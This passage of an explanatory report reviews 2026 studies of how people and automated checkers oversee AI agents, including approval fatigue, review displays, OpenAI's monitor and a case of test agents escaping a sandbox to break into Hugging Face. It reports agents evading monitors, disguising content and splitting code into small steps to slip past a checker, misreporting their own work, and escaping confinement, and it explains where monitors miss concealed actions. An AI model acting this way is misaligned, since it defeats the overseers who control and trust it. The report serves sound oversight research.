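A stronger model from the same company did not solve the problem. With the original requests, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. Claude Code's false alarms on a set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

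Much of the blind spot came from gaps in the information that all the checkers received, so shared model family does not explain all of it. In the common procedure, miss rates for models from several companies ranged from 29% to 87%, and every model improved once the rules were stated. To isolate the effect of model family, researchers would have to give related and unrelated checkers the same complete information and compare which actions each one missed.

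A second checker helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Choosing one from another company may reduce the overlap, but it won't help with a rule that neither checker has been given.

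## Experiments with people who approve and review agents' work

A person who reviews an agent's requests doesn't share the model's training and may know things nobody has written down, such as that a folder belongs to a colleague. But this knowledge helps only if the reviewer notices the one harmful request among many harmless ones. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often people do, and the results depend heavily on what the reviewer can see and how many requests came before.

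### One dangerous command among routine prompts

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default, it also published an experiment on the manual approvals that auto mode replaces. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

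The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Researchers use the term approval fatigue for when people stop looking closely at what they approve after many requests.

Anthropic reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 commands that the checker allowed. The other two numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

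| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the checker's. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

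With this many testers, chance can't explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the experiment's design limits what the gap shows. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped a disk. A developer whose database is at risk may read more carefully, although real users of Claude Code also approve 97% of permission prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment doesn't show whether people become more careful after catching one. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment for the planted command at random. If the vendor didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, which would explain part of the decline.

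The comparison covers only misses. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the checker blocked in the same sessions. The planted commands were also obvious ones, the kind the checker handles best. On the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues used, auto mode missed 81% of harmful actions, and the comparison doesn't show how people would have done on those requests.

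Anthropic sells the automated alternative and published the result in its announcement of the change that the result supports, so an independent replication would be useful, though the numbers are too far apart for a small bias to matter. A larger issue is that Anthropic compared its checker with testers who were clicking through prompts in the middle of other work, as many users do. The result is strong evidence against relying on such prompts, but it provides little evidence about a person who has time, knows the project and faces one important decision. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

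### What the person can see

People did much better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time.

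Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, while Anthropic's testers had to understand a command. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were out of bounds, so participants were often reminded that the agent might overstep. The study also took only about 11 minutes. The actions varied in how objectionable they were. In the group that approved everything by hand, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels. Some participants may have approved actions because they wanted the agent to take them.

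In a second group, a model screened the actions first. It let eight harmless ones through and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overstepped. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Because they made the final decision, the model's correct screening could not stop the actions they approved. Participants who faced 10 prompts were not noticeably stricter than those who faced 18.

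A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked about 40% of the overreach. After statistical adjustment, this was 20.1 percentage points less than when participants were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. For private data, "never" would have blocked every overreaching action without stopping any useful one. Participants could not have known this when they set the rules, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

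An approval prompt may show a command without explaining its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and traced 31 partly to this omission.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller prompt helps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

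Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions with one of four displays. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
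| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. The first two displays left out the user's restriction, so reviewers were in much the same position as the AI checkers that hadn't been told about a rule. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted improvement over the log was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of these two displays.

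For the Northgate payment, the short version would be "Change supplier bank details?" A fuller version would add that the new account number came from an emailed invoice and that the log contains no record of a call-back. The software has to get these facts right. Every consequence statement in the experiment with volunteers was correct, but in a separate test, the software that would produce them detected only 107 of 120 violations. It reported that it lacked the evidence to judge six others and missed the remaining seven, so a reviewer would see no warning about those seven.

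Bad requests were far more common in both experiments than they are in ordinary work. When almost every request is fine, people may return to the habits that Anthropic observed, even with a better prompt.

### Reviewing work after the agent has finished

Reviewers of finished work have more time but far more to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people find errors in the work of Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

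In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could view the agent's plan, steps and screenshots. When they finished, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium membership. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the right answer. One person ordering pizza read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

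The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so the ranking is tentative, and the participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the page.

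For the third study, the researchers built a display around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each item to the relevant screenshot and step. Participants judged eight finished tasks, half with this display and half with the original. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the original, a difference of two judgements out of 48. When participants found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the original. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

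The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers. Two people each rejected one with the old display, and nobody did with the new one. The new display may have saved time, but with only 12 people, the estimates are rough. The interval for time saved on found errors includes zero, and the interval for false confidence barely excludes it.

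Green ticks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so it showed ticks for requirements that the agent had wrongly reported as met.

### Feeling careful and finding the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, distinguished three kinds of oversight that people often treat as one. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check, such as reading code or running a test. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the fault.

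The researchers began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI. Some skipped checks deliberately when little was at stake. Others realised only when something went wrong that they had stopped paying attention. One described exchanging message after message with an agent without thinking about the content.

In the main study, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied tests in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, a fault that the tests didn't catch. Participants were told in the instructions that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

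Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few had simply neglected to check:

| How far the participant got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
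| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without following this path. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Similarly, a clerk can open Northgate's record and confirm that the new account number saved correctly without checking whether anyone made the call.

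Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent longer on tasks in which they caught the defect (10.8 minutes, against 5.8 when they missed it) and went longer without typing. A company that measured its reviewers by clicks or comments could therefore overlook the best reviewing. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

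A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it could easily change in a larger study. After learning which of their earlier solutions had failed, participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

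The tasks were short, the faults were planted, and the share of people who fixed a given fault ranged from 8% to 75%, so 39% isn't a general rate for code review. Still, the study shows why a signature or a review log is weak evidence of oversight, because both record that someone did something, and people also did something in most of the failures here.

### Agreeing in advance what the agent must report

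If reviewers fail to look for the right evidence, a company could require the agent to supply it. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, June 2026) tested this with contracts, which are written instructions that set out the task, the files and commands the agent may use, the evidence it must return and the conditions for accepting the work. In 64 runs, two Claude models carried out ten small programming tasks with either an ordinary request or a contract. Four of the runs used a longer contract with a fixed template for the report.

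The contract changed the agents' reports but made no difference to their work. Every run passed hidden tests, and no agent changed a file outside its limits. With the contract, the share of reports that listed the changed files with reasons rose from 7% to 93%, and the share that stated known limitations rose from zero to 80%. No agent listed remaining risks unless the template required it. Reviewers who didn't know which instructions the agent had received scored the evidence higher with the contract in 22 of 30 matched pairs and lower in none. Runs with the contract used 13% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and took 38% more time.

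This suggests that stating scope and evidence in advance makes work easier to review, but the reviewers were also Claude models, not people, and Schmalbach didn't measure how long a review takes. Because all the work was correct, the experiment can't show whether better reports help a reviewer catch bad work. Dissanayake and colleagues give a reason to doubt it, since participants didn't recognise what revealing evidence meant in five of the 35 tasks in which they had it in front of them.

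The agent also writes the report. One report in the experiment stated that four failing tests had been fixed when there had been only two, and one of the three reviewers didn't flag the error. A list of changed files is useful because a reviewer can compare it with the actual changes, but a statement such as "I confirmed the account by telephone" is useful only if the reviewer can check it against a log the agent can't edit.

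### The case for keeping people in the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue for keeping and supporting human approval, though these results might lead a company to drop it. Companies use agents because agents can work out the steps for themselves, which also means that nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance or test them all before deployment. Reviewing only the output misses errors made along the way, so somebody has to judge whether the agent's actions are appropriate while it works.

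The experiments support this argument in one important respect, which is that people often know something the checker doesn't. Most of the harmful actions in the tests by Yang and colleagues broke only rules that nobody had told the checker, and the owner of the files would have recognised many of these violations at a glance. Some questions have no answer until the user gives one. Three people noticed that the aquarium's ticket prices varied by day, and each wanted a different calculation, so even a better model would have had to ask them which one to use.

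People who review agents' work poorly under poor conditions may still be able to do it well. Hossain and colleagues more than halved unsafe approvals by changing what people saw. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants used manipulative websites alone and while overseeing an agent. According to Hossain and colleagues, overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and took more mental effort.

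Mitchell and colleagues accept that people oversee agents badly today and think continued use makes this worse. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less practice its operators have when they need to step in. They also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't test it. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth reports over accurate ones.

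One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Experience with agents didn't help participants catch silent defects, which gives this reply some support, but a study of 36 people over a single session can't show how a workforce will adapt over years.

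A harder objection is that careful review takes time, and a company that wants it for every action may as well do the work by hand. Human judgement is therefore easiest to justify for a small number of decisions that software has selected and explained. Changing a supplier's bank details is a good candidate, because it happens rarely and a phone call can verify the change.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

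Choosing when to interrupt people is one remedy with some evidence behind it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checkpoints where they should save the most time. Frequent checks interrupt the user, but an error caught late leaves more work to redo. In a test with 48 people, these checkpoints cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. But the model assumes that users can fix every error by redoing the work, which isn't true of a payment to a fraudster.

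| Remedy | Who reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller prompts that state the consequence (Hossain and colleagues) | 80 volunteers | Fewer unsafe approvals than with a short prompt; advantage over a full log uncertain |
| Standing rules set by the user (Yan) | 113 members of the public | Less overreach blocked than with approval of each action |
| Display of requirements and assumptions (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 12 technology workers | Errors found faster, but no more of them; more confidence when wrong |
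| Checkpoints during the task (Zhou and colleagues) | 48 people | Less time; effect on harmful actions not measured |
| Evidence required in advance (Schmalbach) | AI models | More informative reports; effect on people unknown |

Mitchell and colleagues list many more remedies. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks or regularly do the work without AI. Companies could make sure the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from it. Research on older kinds of automation or on AI advice supports some of these ideas, but Mitchell and colleagues present no trials with people overseeing agents. They cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them less reliant on AI. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, found that many were susceptible to deception by agents. It recommends warnings that interrupt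 the user and checks that take little effort.

Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic's experiment measured attention this way, using a planted command. A company could do the same with its own staff and give those who miss an error a break or retraining. None of these studies tested whether this improves later reviews. If alertness fades after a single correct task, as it seemed to for the six people in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the planted errors would have to be frequent. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers might then learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

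## Observation of agents and their overseers at work

Experimenters know which requests are harmful because they planted them. In ordinary work nobody has a complete list of the harmful requests, so usage logs and fieldwork show how people and monitors behave but give only weak evidence of how much they miss. These sources can also show whether anybody reads an agent's requests at all.

### How Claude Code users handle permission prompts

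Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to usage data that Anthropic published in August 2026. In March, Anthropic had reported 93%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

Many commands run without a permission prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% have one allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off altogether.

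Users' habits also change with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be replacing advance approval with occasional supervision, but these figures don't show whether they interrupt the harmful actions.

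### What a 97% approval rate can prove

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click "approve" by reflex, but we can't infer this from the approval rate alone. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful action, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. Someone who never read the prompts and refused 3% at random would approve 97%, and so would a careful reviewer who often disagreed with the agent's methods. To tell these reviewers apart, we would need to know how many of the harmful actions each of them refused.

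In the controlled study, paid testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. If 100 of 100,000 prompts were harmful and users did as well as the testers, they would refuse about 14 harmful prompts and nearly 3,000 harmless ones. As a rough guess, then, fewer than 1 refusal in 200 would prevent any harm.

Developers' accounts suggest that most refusals do have other causes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

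This also helps to explain why users reject so many plans. A plan contains many choices a user might dislike, and a user who has just corrected a plan has some reason to approve the commands that carry it out. The 39% rejection rate shows that users don't accept everything, but it reflects their preferences as well as how carefully they review plans.

The survey provides more direct evidence of inattention. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. That figure was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Only 20% of all respondents said they log or audit what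 their agents do. The sample came from social media, referrals and a paid survey panel, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general.

### Objections to finished work

People who approve nearly every command still often complain about the results. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their messages. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

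Users approve commands one at a time through permission prompts, but they usually object after a whole stretch of work. The sessions contain about nine tool calls for every user message, so someone could approve all nine and still dislike the outcome. Programmers can work this way because they can discard code, whereas the furniture maker can't undo a payment to account 7716. Only 59% of the code the agents wrote ended up in the users' saved changes.

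Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at such objections in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used a model to search 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In 38% of these the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 23% it had misreported its own work. About 90% of the episodes made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust in the agent, but did no irreversible damage.

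That last figure is based only on problems that developers noticed and mentioned in the chat. If an agent changed Northgate's bank details and nobody objected, the data would not include it. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe cases of agents evading monitors and of agents misrepresenting success, each in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

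Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose users had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how harmful the agent's action was and on how explicitly the user had asked for it. On the harm scale, 0 meant a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

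In manual approval mode, 6.3% of flagged sessions contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flags sessions in each mode, which matters because the rates could differ. The safety systems could, hypothetically, flag auto mode sessions three times as often, perhaps because a refusal by the checker draws attention to a session.

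| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 100 | 300 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | About 6 | About 7 |

Auto mode would then look safer in the published comparison while causing slightly more harm. The published figures could instead understate its advantage.

Auto mode was still optional, so the users had also chosen their own mode. People who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves do their riskiest work with manual approval. An agent can't delete rows from a live database if its session has no access to one, so some of the gap may reflect the kind of work people did in each mode. The manual sessions may also have included commands that no person approved, because standing rules still apply there.

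Grading by a model adds further uncertainty. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the severity of damage in their episodes, it matched the experts' labels only 64% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 71% of the time. Anthropic used a different scale and doesn't report a similar check. Random grading errors would tend to shrink a real difference between the two modes, but a grader that was stricter with one mode than the other could create a difference where none exists. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of sessions. Chance could hardly explain the difference if each group had 1,000 sessions, but it easily could if each had 100.

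The comparison is consistent with the tester study, and it gives some reason to think that auto mode is no worse than the way many people use manual approval. It can't show how much harm auto mode prevents. To measure that, a company could switch the default for randomly chosen users first and then grade a random sample of all sessions.

Anthropic reports that the checker refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto, and presents this as evidence that the checker is useful. But at the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured earlier, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one refusal. Most of the refusals at Gusto could therefore be false alarms.

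### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI has monitored a much larger body of work. Its staff use coding agents that can read the documentation and code of some of the company's safeguards, and some of these agents have tried to get around restrictions. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) covered a monitor for these agents that the company described in March 2026.

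The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the complete record of a session after it ended, including the messages, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes it assigned the session a category and a severity level and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers. OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed the alerts of moderate severity. Reviewers saw only the sessions that the monitor flagged, which limited how much of their colleagues' work they read.

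In five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming. The five months ended before the Hugging Face incident in July.

In one case, an agent tried several ways around an "Access is denied" error. It disguised suspicious content and built code in small steps, so that no single step looked obviously wrong, before it switched to a permitted method. OpenAI concluded that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but did not end them. A checker that judged each step separately might have missed the pattern, but a monitor that runs afterwards can't stop a workaround that succeeds.

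### Why nobody knows the monitor's miss rate

To calculate the monitor's miss rate, OpenAI would need to know how many harmful runs there were, including those nobody found. It acknowledges that it can't yet measure the rate with confidence in real use. Its best evidence is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently.

Ecologists estimate the number of animals they can't see by comparing two separate searches, and the same method can estimate how many incidents a monitor misses. Suppose a monitor finds 200 incidents and employees report 20, 10 of which the monitor also found. The monitor caught half of what the employees found, so a reasonable estimate is that it caught half of all incidents and that there were 400 in total. OpenAI's monitor caught everything the employees found, so the same reasoning would put its miss rate at zero.

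But this works only if the two searches are independent. Employees and monitors both tend to notice conspicuous incidents, such as deleted files, and an agent that concealed its actions well could escape both. The number of reports matters too, since with 30 the monitor could still be missing up to about 10% of the incidents that employees notice.

OpenAI could instead have people read a random sample of the runs that the monitor passed. If 1 in 100,000 of these runs contained a serious incident (100 in every ten million), reviewers would have to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Testing the monitor on planted harmful runs takes less work. OpenAI's latest monitor caught every attempt in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI says the test was easier than real use in several respects.

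The monitor covered more than 99.9% of traffic. The rest, mostly from custom or local setups, could still amount to thousands of runs in every ten million, which is not obviously negligible compared with only 1,000 moderate alerts.

### One fly in place of the group

Logs show what people clicked but rarely what they understood, which two qualitative studies examined more closely. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork at sites including a computational biology laboratory where scientists test whether agents can do ordinary research tasks.

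In one task, an agent had to use videos of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to calculate the averages for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent returned a file with values inside the permitted range, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. They then reviewed its method and found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer on another recording. The shortcut also discarded the variation between flies that made the comparison scientifically meaningful.

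The scientists found the shortcut because their job was to evaluate agents. They set tasks and examined the records afterwards, without watching the agents continuously. The episode shows that experts with time and a full record can catch such an error, but it does not show how often a busy scientist would.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires four things, which also apply to a clerk at the furniture maker.

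| Condition | What the person needs | In the Northgate case |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An understanding of what the agent can do and how it fails | The agent may take a bank account from an email |
| Observation | A usable view of its steps as well as its output | The log contains no call-back |
| Control | The means to direct and limit its actions | The clerk can make changes of bank details wait for approval |
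| Intervention | The ability to step in before the harm is done | The clerk can cancel the payment before Friday at 4 p.m. |

In the systems observed, developers had put most of their effort into ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, because a prompt is easier to build than a clear account of what the agent has done. But controls such as a pause button are of little use if the clerk overseeing the agent can't tell when to use them.

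Giving overseers more information doesn't always help them. In an example Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling more than 7,000 words, to answer one geography question. The laboratory's lead researcher used a better aid to check another analysis, a plot of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should alternate as the fly walks, so a glance at the plot can reveal a serious mistake, though not an error that shifts all the labels by one video frame, because the plot would still look plausible.

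### Reviewing code in an unfamiliar language

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could do, agreeing a plan with it and dividing the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because small tasks finish quickly, and did most of their checking at the end.

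To save time, the developers relied on four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer, who had released a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, Go, said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

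The feature worked, but even after reading every line, this developer could not have recognised many of the mistakes that a Go programmer would look for. Relying on tests carries a similar risk. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed most of the defects that the supplied tests didn't catch.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all the interviews predate the current generation of agents. A year later, 57% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The change might be due to longer tasks or to the wording, since "watching" can mean anything from reading each step to glancing at a window. Passi worked on both qualitative studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated teams.

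### People left to absorb the blame

If a company requires a person to approve an agent's actions, that person may be held responsible for errors they had no realistic way to detect. Passi and Singh call this a "moral crumple zone", a term from a 2019 paper by Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the person absorbs the blame for a failure that other people's decisions helped to cause.

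Suppose a clerk at the furniture maker approves a prompt that reads only "Change supplier bank details?", one of 60 that morning. When the real Northgate asks for its money, the log shows that the clerk approved the change. It doesn't show that the software vendor left the source of the account number out of the prompt, or that a manager allowed no time for checking. The approval didn't prevent the fraud, and this record makes it easy to discipline the clerk for it.

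Neither qualitative study documents a case of this, so it remains a warning about how companies might assign responsibility. Passi and Singh recommend that anyone who has to oversee an agent also gets the time, training and authority to stop it, and that companies secure access to the relevant logs before they adopt a system. An investigator could then examine how the prompt was designed as well as what the overseer clicked.

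### Where observation and experiments disagree

Experiments on approval prompts test what people do when they look at a prompt, but usage data show that people often don't look at one. Hossain and colleagues found that a fuller prompt reduced approvals of unsafe requests from 55% to 24%. If prompts are off for a quarter of unsafe requests, the share that goes through would fall only from 66% to 43%. Standing rules would reduce the benefit further.

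Real use also produces failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a new model exposed unwanted behaviour that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those cases and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it.

Anthropic's checker did better than routine manual approval in both the tester study and real sessions, but the size of its advantage differed. In the tester study, people let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as the checker did. Among flagged real sessions, serious harm was only 2.6 times as common with manual approval as with the checker. The two ratios measure different things, and part of the difference probably arises because the commands planted in the study were obvious, while the harm that remains in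 real sessions includes cases that are hard for the checker to catch. A company that switched from manual approval to the checker would probably see less than an eightfold reduction in harm.

The evidence on whether bad experiences make people careful is also mixed. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught more hidden defects just after a visible failure. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, although the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The experiment measured how people behaved in the minutes after a failure they had experienced themselves, while most developers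 in the survey may only have heard about someone else's. A company could test whether warnings make developers more careful by telling a randomly chosen half of them about a recent incident and then comparing how both halves respond to planted requests.

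## A case report: the independent investigation at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI monitored almost all of its coding agents' sessions, but in July 2026 it had no such monitor running on other agents that were taking internal security tests. In these tests, each agent had to break into a target program, alone and without internet access. Many of them got out of this confinement, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

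This happened during testing. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and let some of them reason for far longer than its customers can. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the harness and standing instructions used in its products. The furniture maker therefore can't use these agents' behaviour to estimate how its invoice agent will behave.

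The weaknesses in oversight apply more readily to other companies, since any company can leave one kind of work unmonitored or fail to pass on a warning. One of the causes may apply too. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198. An invoice agent also has no permitted way to finish if it can't get a supplier's account confirmed. Gans and Holden recommended giving credit for stopping in such cases, and OpenAI is expanding the rewards for models that report a broken task or stop safely.

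A single case can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened, but not how common such failures are. Nobody can repeat the events of July 2026 with one more safeguard to test whether it would have helped.

### Three failures of oversight

OpenAI's reasoning monitors ran on many training runs and on most work by internal coding agents, but neither they nor auto-review ran on these tests. The 99.9% coverage figure applied only to coding agents, so a manager who took it as company-wide would have overlooked the agents with the fewest other safeguards.

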